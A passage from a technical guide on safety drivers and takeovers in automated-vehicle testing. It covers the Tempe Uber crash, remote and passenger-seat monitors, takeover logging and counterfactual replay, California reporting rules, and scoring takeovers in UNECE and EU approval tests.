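Removing the delay alone wouldn't have prevented the collision. The system could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Increasing the braking at that rate for the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by only about 13 km/h.

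The driver had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

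NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash. This seems to understate the time available. NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact, but a car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. By NTSB's speed and braking figures, full braking from about 1.1 seconds before impact would have stopped the car just in time.

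Better training or more breaks probably wouldn't have helped. NTSB ruled out inexperience and fatigue as factors. The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening. The safeguards that could have made a difference are set against the clock here:

| Safeguard | When it could have acted | Likely effect | Status that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
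| Regular review of cabin video | Before the trip | Could have exposed any earlier phone use | Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos |
| Second crew member | Throughout the trip | Could have discouraged the phone use or called out the pedestrian | Uber had removed this person about five months earlier |
| Alarm after three seconds of looking away | During the 26.5-second glance on the previous lap, and finally about 3 s before impact | The earlier alarms could have stopped the habit; the last left just under 2 s in which to start braking | Not fitted |
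| Uber's later software, in simulation | More than 4 s before impact | Braking early enough to prevent the crash | Not yet developed |
| Attentive driver | From about 3.9 s before impact, when the car left a bend | Enough time to stop | The driver was looking down |
| Volvo's collision warning, in simulation | 2.5 s before impact | An alarm with about 1.4 s in which to start braking | Switched off during automated driving |
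| Volvo's automatic braking, in simulation | 1.4 s before impact | No collision in 17 of 20 variations; impact below 16 km/h in the others | Switched off during automated driving |
| Uber's own alarm | 0.2 s before impact | Too late to help | Worked as designed |

The Volvo results assume ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber had switched off Volvo's systems because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

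The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager at the time. When it resumed road tests in December 2018, it used two-person crews and drove no faster than 40 km/h.

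### Monitors in the passenger seat or at a remote desk

Some companies now use people who can't take over in the way most test plans assume. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat. According to Electrek, the monitor had buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. Teslarati described an early intervention in which a monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" when a delivery van was parking in front of the car. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* pointed out that the monitor had to get out and move to the driver's seat to drive the car.

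Under SAE International's definition, an in-vehicle fallback test driver must be able to brake, accelerate, steer and select a gear, so a monitor with only a stop button doesn't qualify. Electrek reported that Tesla moved its monitors to the driver's seat for motorway trips in September 2025. *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin* (Awan, 2026) reports that the company began offering rides with no monitor on board in January 2026.

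Remote staff are even less able to intervene in time. According to TechSpot, Tesla told a US senator in March 2026 that its remote operators could take control only as a last resort, when the car was moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less. They could then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo's remote staff advise the system but don't drive the car. About 70 of them are on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With more than 40 cars per person, they can't watch each one for a missed lane change.

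| Position | Controls | If the car misses a lane change at 80 km/h | If the car starts an unsafe lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steering wheel and pedals | Can brake or steer | Can steer back or brake |
| Passenger seat, Tesla in 2025 | Buttons to stop or pull over | Can stop the car if there is enough distance | Can't steer back; stopping may leave the car across two lanes |
| Remote desk, Tesla | Steering and speed, but only once the car has almost stopped | Can help after the car has stopped | Can't act in time |
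| Remote desk, Waymo | Advice to the system | Can suggest what to do next | Can't act in time |

A stop button is therefore a reasonable safeguard at a blocked lane, where braking is usually the right response, but a poor one when the car is moving into another vehicle's path. A test plan that relies on the button should establish how quickly and how hard the car brakes after someone presses it, and whether the button still works if the driving software fails.

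Moving a stopped car remotely can create new problems. By UNECE's formula, a car limited to 16 km/h needs a gap of about 184 metres to pull out in front of a vehicle doing 130 km/h. On a fast road, driving it around traffic cones could therefore be more dangerous than leaving it there until someone can close the lane. Remotely driven cars can also crash at low speed. Electrek (2026) counted three crashes of Tesla robotaxis under remote control. In one, the operator drove into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in another into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

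Little common guidance exists for these jobs. SAE International left remote test drivers out of J3018 in 2020 because too little was known about them. *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026), an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that their safety practices for remote staff differed widely.

Companies still test with conventional safety drivers before removing them. Waymo tested in Austin for six months with safety drivers and another six without before it opened its service there, according to Electrek. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Nuro removed the onboard safety drivers from the Lucid cars it is testing with Uber in the San Francisco Bay Area. The partners plan to carry employees first and expect to open to the public in early 2027.

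### Legal responsibility when the driver fails to act

The Tempe case shows that a safety driver can face criminal charges even when the software is driving. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber.

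The parties never agreed on what Vasquez was looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The defence also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

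Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch video while driving. The case ended in a plea, so no jury decided how those duties apply to someone supervising an automated system. Other jurisdictions may differ, but a safety driver should assume that a driver's duties apply whenever they sit at the controls. Britain's trial code expects the safety driver to make sure the car obeys traffic law.

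In American and English law, an employer is generally liable to pay compensation for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, and may also be liable for its own failures in training or supervision. The NTSB's findings don't determine that liability, because the board doesn't assign legal fault and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

Responsibility is less clear when the person isn't in the driver's seat. Electrek found that Tesla's federal report on its third remote-control crash, in Houston, listed the operator as "Remote (Commercial / Test)". A remote operator who steers into a barricade is doing much the same job as a driver and could reasonably face similar duties. A passenger-seat monitor would be harder to blame for failing to steer away from a collision, since the company chose to give that person only a stop button.

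## Recording takeovers and working out what they show

Engineers can learn little from a takeover unless they can reconstruct the seconds before and after it. If the log shows only that the driver took control at 14:32, nobody can tell whether the driver did so because the car was about to hit traffic cones or because it was time for a break.

### What to record

Suppose the test car in the opening example is still doing 80 km/h in the closed lane when the safety driver brakes, 100 metres before the first cone. The car stops 38 metres short of it. A useful record might read:

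| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 14:32:07.40, 100 m before the first cone |
| Speed | 80 km/h |
| Surrounding traffic | Left lane empty for 200 m behind; a van 33 m behind in the same lane, also at 80 km/h |
| System state | Automated mode on, no fault or warning; the system has detected the cones but plans to go straight on |
| Who or what started it | The driver, without a transition demand |
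| Control inputs | Brake pedal at 14:32:07.40; automated mode off at 14:32:07.48; no steering; average braking 4 m/s² |
| Driver's reason | "No indicator, and it wasn't slowing down." |

The log needs separate times for the driver's first input and the end of automated mode. If the automation switched off first, the driver was reacting to a system that had already stopped driving. In recordings of ordinary Level 2 drivers, Wang and Zhou found that the first braking or steering input typically came only 0.08 seconds before the switch-off, so the ten readings a second that the British trial code recommends may be too few to show which came first. A driver can also cancel the automation with a button or stalk, which pedal and steering data don't show, so the log should cover those controls too.

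The team should keep both the video and the system's own list of detected objects, because the two don't always match. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the recorded signals missed that vehicle, picked it up late or otherwise didn't match the video. In the roadworks example, the cones appear in both the video and the list, so the fault is more likely to be in planning. Cones that appeared only in the video would point to a fault in detection.

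Wang and Zhou saved the ten seconds before each takeover and the ten seconds after. For a missed lane change, it would be better to save the 30 seconds before, since the car may have passed up a good gap well before it reached the cones.

The driver's reason for taking over is the only item that sensors cannot record. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants test crews trained to document safety concerns and encouraged to share them openly. A co-driver can write the reason down at once, and a driver working alone can say it aloud for the cabin microphone. The team should still check the reason against the recorded data, because the driver's account after the Tempe crash conflicted with the data from that crash.

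### Necessary, cautious, planned and accidental takeovers

A takeover is necessary if the car would otherwise have hit something or put somebody in danger. It is cautious if the driver had a safety reason but the car would probably have driven safely without it. It is planned if the driver ends automated driving for a reason unrelated to the car's behaviour at that moment, such as the end of a test. It is accidental if the driver didn't mean to take control.

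| Type | Typical record | Example near the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Small or shrinking safety margin, no adequate response from the system | The car is 50 m from the cones at 80 km/h and hasn't braked |
| Cautious | Large margin, and a reason that refers to what might happen next | The driver brakes 250 m away because a lorry on the left is drifting |
| Planned | An entry in the test plan or trip schedule made beforehand | The crew ends the run at the last junction before the closure |
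| Accidental | A brief input with no hazard nearby, often followed by re-engagement | The driver's knee knocks the steering wheel |

The consortium avoids the word "disengagement" because people use it for all of these, including a stop to let the driver rest. Mixing them up also wastes engineering work. *DRARL* (2025) analysed 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and describes a method for retraining driving software on the situations that caused them. The method has to identify "casual" takeovers, and those caused by something other than the software's decisions, so that engineers don't retrain the software to fix a fault it doesn't have.

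Planned and accidental takeovers are fairly easy to identify from a good record, but it is harder to tell a necessary takeover from a cautious one. *InterScenes* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers with ordinary traffic encounters, using a production car with assisted driving in Shanghai. The median of the shortest time to collision in each episode was 0.97 seconds for takeovers and 2.99 seconds for ordinary encounters. Most of these takeovers were evidently close calls, though the dataset contained only about 70.

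In at least one case, however, the driver took over while the margins were still large. The driver explained in an interview that they had intervened because of how the situation was likely to develop. Tian and colleagues call this an "anticipatory" takeover, as opposed to a "reactive" one. Without the interview, an analyst might have dismissed the takeover as needless.

At the roadworks, the driver took over for the last 100 metres, so nobody saw whether the car would have crashed without the takeover.

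### Counterfactual replay

Engineers can estimate what would have happened by running the scene again in simulation without the driver's intervention. This is known as counterfactual replay, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* sets out how Waymo did it:

1. Engineers reconstruct the moment of takeover from the car's recorded position, direction, speed and acceleration.
2. They leave out the driver's input and run the driving software on the recorded sensor data. Waymo used the software version that was in the car that day, since a newer one might already contain a fix.
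3. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
5. They run the scene again, count any remaining contact as a simulated collision and estimate its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The fourth step is necessary because other people reacted to what the safety driver did. Waymo gives the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver speeds up again after seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing, the recorded vehicle behind will hit it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

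Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. It counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. None was likely to cause severe injuries, though eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation.

In two of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was moving sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane. One vehicle was travelling more than 30 mph over the speed limit, and the other had entered a turning lane early. The Waymo car hit no fixed object in reality or simulation, which is encouraging for a car approaching cones. But the speed limits on these roads were no higher than 45 mph (72 km/h), and Waymo assessed its own product with its own models.

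An older result looks far worse, but it covers only takeovers by drivers who believed they had to act immediately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that simulations by Google and Waymo suggested about one in five of these reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. The 99.9% figure covers every occasion on which automated mode ended, including routine ones. The share of necessary takeovers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which takeovers were counted.

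### The assumed behaviour of other people

The results of a replay depend heavily on how the other road users behave in it. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving programs in reconstructed scenes. When the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded vehicle drove into the back of a test car that had left its original path. When the traffic could react, such collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched runs, while collisions that were the test car's fault did not change significantly. It is still unclear whether the reactive traffic drove like real people.

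The problem remains even with more realistic traffic, because somebody still has to decide how cautious the simulated drivers are. *Apollo World* (2026) reports a collision rate of 3.8% in a set of busy scenes with its default settings. The rate was 2.1% when the other road users behaved as conservatively as possible and 15.6% when they were as aggressive as possible. A company could therefore make the same software look about seven times safer by testing it in the most conservative traffic instead of the most aggressive.

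Waymo's published results use a single predicted response for each road user. The company chose this for simplicity and acknowledges that real drivers vary and that other methods can capture the range. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses replay to estimate collision rates and compare them with those of human drivers, and calls a correct understanding of human reactions "critical". Reporting a range of results, from attentive drivers to slow ones, would be more honest than reporting one number.

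### Replaying the missed lane change

In the roadworks example, the replay starts with the car 100 metres from the cones, travelling at 80 km/h, and the driver's foot off the brake. The car might then do one of three things.

The car might stop just short of the cones. If it starts braking 90 metres away and slows at 3 m/s², it needs 82 metres to stop. In that case, the driver's takeover was a precaution against hitting the cones, but the car still missed the lane change.

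The car might change lanes late. A gentle lane change takes about 83 metres at this speed, so a car that starts at 90 metres can just complete it. But it no longer has the extra 67 metres it would need to indicate for three seconds first. The team should record a late lane change with too little warning to others, and check the gap on the left as it would for any other lane change.

The car might instead hit the cones. If the software doesn't brake until the car is 30 metres away and then slows at 5 m/s², the car reaches them at about 50 km/h. In that case, the takeover was necessary, and the car failed both to change lanes and to stop.

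The van complicates the first outcome, because whether the safety driver prevented a crash depends on the reaction time assumed for the van's driver. The van is 33 metres behind the test car, or 1.5 seconds at 80 km/h. If its driver takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the test car, the van stops with 11 metres to spare. If the driver takes two seconds, the van hits the test car while going about 22 km/h faster than it.

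*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. It simulated remotely driven cars that lose connection and brake to a stop with a human driver behind them. With moderate braking, 19% of the selected scenarios ended in a rear-end collision if the following driver took 2 seconds to react, and 37% did at 2.5 seconds.

Waymo's procedure, as published, might overlook the risk of a collision with the van. The recorded van slowed down when the safety driver braked, so it stays well clear of a simulated car that brakes later and more gently. Because the two don't overlap, the simulation keeps the van's recorded movements and doesn't model what its driver would have done without the early braking. For a car that stops in its lane, engineers should therefore model the vehicle behind even when the first check finds no overlap.

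The sensor data are also incomplete, because the real car stopped 38 metres short of the cones and its cameras never recorded the final approach. If the software had not detected the cones by then, the engineers would have to generate artificial images of that stretch to test whether it would have detected them closer up, and the result would depend partly on how realistic those images were. A track run with soft cones would be better evidence.

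### California's disengagement reports and their replacement

Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as the deactivation of automated mode when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". Companies with a test permit had to report these events by 1 January each year.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now abolished those reports. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of rules in force since 28 April 2026, requires a company testing with a safety driver to report each takeover made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

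Each report gives the date, time, coordinates and cause, in language a non-technical person can understand. The categories of cause include software, hardware, construction and the actions of other road users. The DMV can also ask for details such as camera footage, the system's braking and steering commands, and sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event. A company can't leave out a failure just because its simulation predicts that nothing would have happened, which is sensible because simulation results depend heavily on their assumptions.

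Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting starts on 26 August 2026. Companies that have deployed Level 3 cars must report quarterly on any comparable takeovers by fallback users that they learn of.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are no longer "the most meaningful metric" of safety. The industry had argued for changing the reporting rule. The DMV says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old regulation's definition was narrower. Companies had to decide when safety "required" a takeover, and they probably didn't all decide the same way.

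The new definition also leaves room for judgement. A broken sensor that misses the cones is plainly a malfunction, but if every component works and the software makes a poor decision to stay in lane, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The missed lane change might then appear in none of the new reports. Companies must report hard braking only when it happens in automated mode, and in the example the driver braked. They must report immobilised cars only if the cars were operating without a driver.

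### Takeover rates as a safety measure

The last annual figures cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to California DMV (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated from them that the developer Nuro had one disengagement every 646 miles in 2025, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024. It used the figures to question Uber's planned robotaxi service with Lucid cars.

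Those figures don't show that Nuro's cars are more dangerous than a competitor's, because companies test on different roads, set different thresholds for when their drivers should take over and count different events. A motorway test will usually produce fewer takeovers than one in a crowded city centre. The drop from 2,044 miles to 646 is too large to be chance, but harder routes, a new vehicle or stricter instructions to drivers could each have caused it.

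Waymo's figures show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. In 2019 its cars in California averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Its Phoenix data count every time automated mode ended, and 29 simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of those disengagements. That implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. The roads differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference.

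Publishing the rate also gives companies a reason to want fewer takeovers, and the quickest way to get fewer is for drivers to wait longer before taking over, which can be dangerous. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a study of training methods for driving software, tested the timing of takeovers in simulation. When an expert took over 0.3 seconds later than planned, the rate of collisions with the road user that had prompted the takeover rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Real safety drivers usually act earlier than this, so the effect on the road may be smaller. Drivers can also start waiting longer without being told to. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust the car more, even if the system hasn't changed.

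A trend within one company can still be informative because it avoids many of the differences between companies. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 people learning to drive cars remotely for the company Vay in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board. Interventions per 100 kilometres fell sharply over each trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. The study covered one operating area and excluded interventions caused by technical faults or other people's mistakes, which limits other explanations for the fall. But only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed data beyond 500 kilometres, so part of the improvement may reflect which trainees remained in the data.

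A developer that wants to use the trend in its own takeover rate should keep the routes and takeover rules the same, and record how much time or distance was left at each takeover. If the rate falls while this margin stays the same, the software is probably improving. If the margin shrinks as well, the drivers may just be waiting longer to take over.

California's replacements include reports of hard braking, which is less open to interpretation. A company must report each time the car, in automated mode, brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. But a report doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since braking hard for a child is correct, and a car that should have braked but didn't produces no report.

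Real and simulated collisions are closer to what the public cares about, but they are rare. Waymo's 47 contacts amount to one every 130,000 miles. At that rate, Nuro would have expected about one contact in all of 2025, too few to show whether its software was getting better.

For lane changes, the team can count the times the car needed to change lanes and could have done so safely, and report how many it missed. A car that misses two out of 40 has a 5% failure rate, no matter how many miles of empty road it drives in between.

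## How a takeover counts in approval tests

When a safety driver takes over during an approval test, the assessor has to decide whether to fail the car, void the run or repeat it. UNECE's Regulation 157 contains no rule for that decision. In the text published in March 2023, neither the annex on track tests nor the annex on road tests mentions a safety driver or specifies when anyone must intervene or how to score an intervention.

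The approval test concerns what the car had to do, while the driver's duty to act is set by other rules, such as the test permit or the track's rules. An assessor can therefore usually decide the result by checking which requirement the run was testing and whether the car had already broken it when the driver took over. This is an inference from the regulation, and another authority might reason differently. The manufacturer and the authority should agree on the scoring in writing before the first run.

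### Track tests under Regulation 157

The technical service must conduct or witness every track test. If the car can change lanes, UNECE requires test runs in at least the situations below, with different vehicles, including a motorcycle that approaches from behind. The first two columns of the table follow the regulation, and the third is inference.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | If the safety driver takes over |
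|---|---|---|
| Room to change lanes in normal driving | The car changes lanes | The car hasn't shown that it can change lanes |
| A vehicle approaching from behind rules out a change | The car stays in its lane | Failed if the car had started to cross the line, otherwise inconclusive |
| An equally fast vehicle follows in the next lane | The car stays in its lane | As above |
| A vehicle is alongside in the next lane | The car stays in its lane | As above |
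| Room to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre | The car changes lanes | The car hasn't shown that it can do this |
| Another vehicle starts moving into the same space | The car reacts to avoid a collision | Failed if the car had left it too late to react, otherwise inconclusive |

UNECE's requirements apply to every combination of speed, curvature and other conditions in which the system should work. On that wording, four good runs can't make up for one in which the car moves into the path of a motorcycle. UNECE doesn't set a pass mark like the five successes out of seven in NHTSA's collision warning test.

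A run is harder to score when the car stays in its lane even though the next one is free. The car may have done nothing dangerous, but the tests have to show that the system can change lanes correctly, and a lane change completed by the safety driver doesn't show that. The authority can repeat the run once it knows why the car stayed in its lane. If the car still doesn't change lanes, the manufacturer could drop regular lane changes from its application, since UNECE requires these tests only for cars that can change lanes. A system that operates above 60 km/h would still need to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

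UNECE has a separate stopping test, in which a car travelling at speeds up to the system's maximum must avoid hitting a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, or a target that represents a blocked lane. If the safety driver brakes while the car still has room to stop by itself, the run is inconclusive and the assessor should repeat it. UNECE forbids tests that endanger the people involved, but testers can use soft targets and can replace other traffic with driverless robot vehicles.

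In some runs, no safety driver could respond in time. For each type of critical traffic situation, the authority must include "difficult" cases if there are any. Under one of UNECE's two methods for classifying cases, a case is difficult if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision but braking at 7.6 m/s² can.

Suppose another car moves into the test car's lane at 60 km/h while the test car is doing 100. With no delay before braking, the test car needs a gap of 12.3 metres to avoid a collision if it brakes at 5 m/s², or 8.1 metres at 7.6 m/s². The difficult cases lie between those two distances. If a safety driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres before braking starts. Even with an initial gap of 12.3 metres and braking at 7.6 m/s², the test car then hits the other car at a relative speed of about 30 km/h. The driver can't be relied on to prevent a collision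 in these cases, so the other vehicle has to be a soft target.

The authority must also cover situations in which a collision is unavoidable, where a crash isn't a failure in itself. The manufacturer must show that the system doesn't "unreasonably" switch its control strategy, which presumably rules out braking gently just because a crash is inevitable, as Uber's software did in Tempe. It may do so with documents instead of a test if the authority agrees. An assessor shouldn't count a takeover in such a run as a failure to avoid the crash.

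### Road tests under Regulation 157

Road tests begin once the car has passed the track tests and the authority has completed a risk assessment. UNECE doesn't specify what this assessment must contain. The assessment would be a sensible place to record who will sit at the controls, when that person must take over and how the assessor will treat the result.

The authority chooses the routes and times of day. The car must be free of faults. It must also drive among ordinary road users, because UNECE counts a test on a public road closed to other traffic as a track test. The manufacturer may switch on extra monitoring functions but may not modify the systems that do the driving.

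For a system that changes lanes, the mandatory scenarios include lane changes with and without surrounding traffic, merging at a motorway entry and merging where a lane ends. In heavy congestion, the car must merge at a lane end at least five times. Roadworks and closed lanes are only "recommended". If they don't come up during the tests, the manufacturer may supply documents instead, with the authority's agreement. A car can therefore gain approval without an official seeing it approach a closed lane in real traffic, although it must pass the blocked-lane test on a track.

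UNECE asks for at least five operating hours in heavy congestion, where traffic averages 15 to 55 km/h. If the system also works in free-flowing traffic, it asks for at least ten operating hours there. Alternatively, 16 hours of testing is enough. Either way, the tests must cover every mandatory scenario. Time that the safety driver spends driving after a takeover shouldn't count towards the operating hours, but it could arguably count towards the 16-hour alternative, which UNECE describes only as "testing".

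The authority also has to decide what to record. UNECE lists 13 minimum data channels, including the car's speed and acceleration, its position in the lane, and the distance and speed of the vehicles ahead, behind and in the target lane. None of them records the driver's steering or pedal inputs, or whether the system was active. An assessor with only these channels might see the car slow down before the cones without knowing whether the system or the driver braked. The authority can demand any other data the system uses or generates, and it should ask for the driver's inputs and the system's status.

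Nobody may modify the road-test data or remove any of it from the assessment. UNECE also requires the authority to use the data even if the car collides or has to make an emergency manoeuvre. Because crash data stays in the assessment, the assessor should also keep the record of a takeover that prevented a crash.

According to UNECE, one purpose of the road test is to help the authority find areas that need further assessment, through more tests or another look at the manufacturer's documents. An unexplained takeover is clearly one of these areas. Replaying the scene in simulation may help to explain the takeover, but UNECE doesn't accept simulation as a substitute for the physical tests. If the safety driver took over during a merge, the merge doesn't count as completed, even if the car merges safely in the replay.

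### Failed, void or repeated

A run is void if the test itself went wrong, and failed if the car broke a requirement. Many takeovers fit neither category because the driver acted before anyone could tell what the car would do. The scheme below is again inference, except for the override tests, which the regulation requires.

| What happened | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The car had already broken a requirement when the driver took over | Failed | The manufacturer corrects the cause, and the authority decides which earlier runs to repeat |
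| The car hadn't broken a requirement, but the driver couldn't safely wait | Inconclusive | Repeat the run with a soft target or more room |
| The car correctly asked the driver to take over, and the driver did | Counts in the system's favour | Check that the request came early enough |
| The test called for the driver to override the system | Pass or fail, depending on how the system responded | Assess the override alone |
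| The team set the run up wrongly, for instance at the wrong speed | Void | Repeat the run and keep the record |
| The driver took control by accident | Void as a lane change test | Check whether the controls are too easy to knock |

The last row matters because UNECE requires protection against unintentionally switching the system off. If the driver's knee bumps the wheel during a lane change run, it can spoil the run and also reveal a fault in this protection.

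One takeover can also produce several results. Suppose the car in the opening example is in an approval test, and the safety driver brakes 100 metres before the cones. If the manufacturer has declared that the car can change lanes there, the car hasn't shown that it can. It is unknown whether the car would have stopped, because it still had enough room to do so. If the design relies on the driver at roadworks, and the system should have asked the driver to take over by then but hadn't, it has failed that requirement, however early the driver braked.

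Assessors should be wary of voiding a run in which the car also did something dangerous. If a van strays into a lane the track team was supposed to keep empty and the test car cuts in front of it, the planned run is void. But the car has still made an unsafe lane change in conditions it should be able to handle, so the assessor should also record a failure. On public roads, where nobody controls the other traffic, another driver's unexpected move is part of the test and hardly ever a reason to void it.

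If the manufacturer repeats a failed run without changing anything, a pass is weak evidence that the car is reliable. A car that fails one run in five will still pass the next attempt 80% of the time. If the manufacturer changes the software first, the earlier passes belong to a different version, and the authority has to decide how many still count. If the change affects how the car plans lane changes, repeating all the lane change runs would be reasonable.

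### What five successful merges prove

Suppose the car merges at a lane end five times in heavy traffic, and the safety driver never has to intervene. If the car fails a proportion *p* of such merges, its chance of completing five in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. The highest failure rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

If a car completes all five merges in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A car that fails one merge in five on average has about a one-in-three chance of completing all five.

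| Merges without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the merges are independent and comparable. Five merges at the same junction during one rush hour are not independent, and they are not typical of merges at other junctions. If the manufacturer updates the software after the second merge, only the last three test the final version, and the limit rises to 63%.

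Discarding a takeover makes the result look better than it is. If the car attempts six merges and the safety driver has to intervene in one, the true failure rate could be as high as 58%, at 95% confidence. If the team voids that run and reports only the other five, this upper limit falls to 45%.

UNECE asks for at least five repetitions but doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a car that merges successfully five times out of 12, with the safety driver taking over the other seven times, could appear to meet the requirement if the report listed only the successes. Merges completed by the driver shouldn't count towards the five, because UNECE lists the required repetitions under lane changes "performed by the system". The report should also give the number of lane ends the car approached, including those where it waited and never merged.

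Five merges are too few to establish a failure rate, and UNECE intends the road test to complement the track tests and the review of the manufacturer's documents. The small number still affects how an assessor should treat a takeover, because one necessary intervention is a large part of the evidence.

### Driverless vehicles under the EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) leaves the assessor with much the same problem. It covers driverless vehicles that work in a set area or on a set route, as well as automated valet parking. Its general test provisions and lane change tests contain no rule on when a safety driver must intervene or how to score an intervention. As in Regulation 157, the pass and fail criteria come from the performance requirements, and the tests must not endanger the people involved.

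The lane change tests are similar too, but add merging into an occupied lane. The Commission doesn't say how many times a vehicle must merge at a lane end, so an authority that wants more than one merge has to ask for it.

A vehicle that cannot change lanes doesn't have to take these tests, but it must still avoid hitting anything that blocks its lane. Its other tests must also confirm that it doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often. A shuttle that halts behind every parked van might pass the collision test and still fail on traffic flow. If the safety driver regularly steers round the vans, the assessor may never see the disruption. The record should therefore show how long the shuttle would have been stuck, or at least that this is unknown.

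The Commission's list of scenarios covers roadworks more fully than Regulation 157 does. It includes road maintenance marked by signs and cones, which the tests must include if it falls within the vehicle's ODD. A manufacturer can avoid that test by excluding roadworks from the ODD, but the authority must also check how the system behaves when it reaches the edge of its ODD, and a driverless shuttle that doesn't detect that it has reached the cones would fail that check.

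The biggest difference is that any "on-board operator" of an approved driverless vehicle may not drive it. The operator can order a minimal risk manoeuvre or, while the vehicle is stationary, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. Some vehicles also have a manual mode, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. Under Regulation 157, a driver who responds to a correct transition demand helps to show that the system works. If a test driver takes the wheel of a moving driverless shuttle, the takeover can't count in the vehicle's favour because the approved design can't rely on it.

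Whether ordering a minimal risk manoeuvre counts as a takeover depends on why the operator orders it. If the manufacturer's safety concept gives the operator that job, for example when a passenger falls ill, the order is part of normal operation. If the operator gives the order because the shuttle hasn't detected the cones, the shuttle stops safely only because a person saw what the system missed. The assessor should treat that as a takeover, even though nobody touched the steering wheel.

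The March 2026 amendment did not change the lane change tests, but it added an annex on automated valet parking. The annex includes override tests from outside and inside the car. In the inside test, someone uses the controls while the car is moving, and the car must respond according to the manufacturer's declared strategy. Under the European Commission's rules, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking feature, based on the existing requirements. An authority could use that power to state in advance how it will score an unplanned intervention.

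### Who sees the takeover

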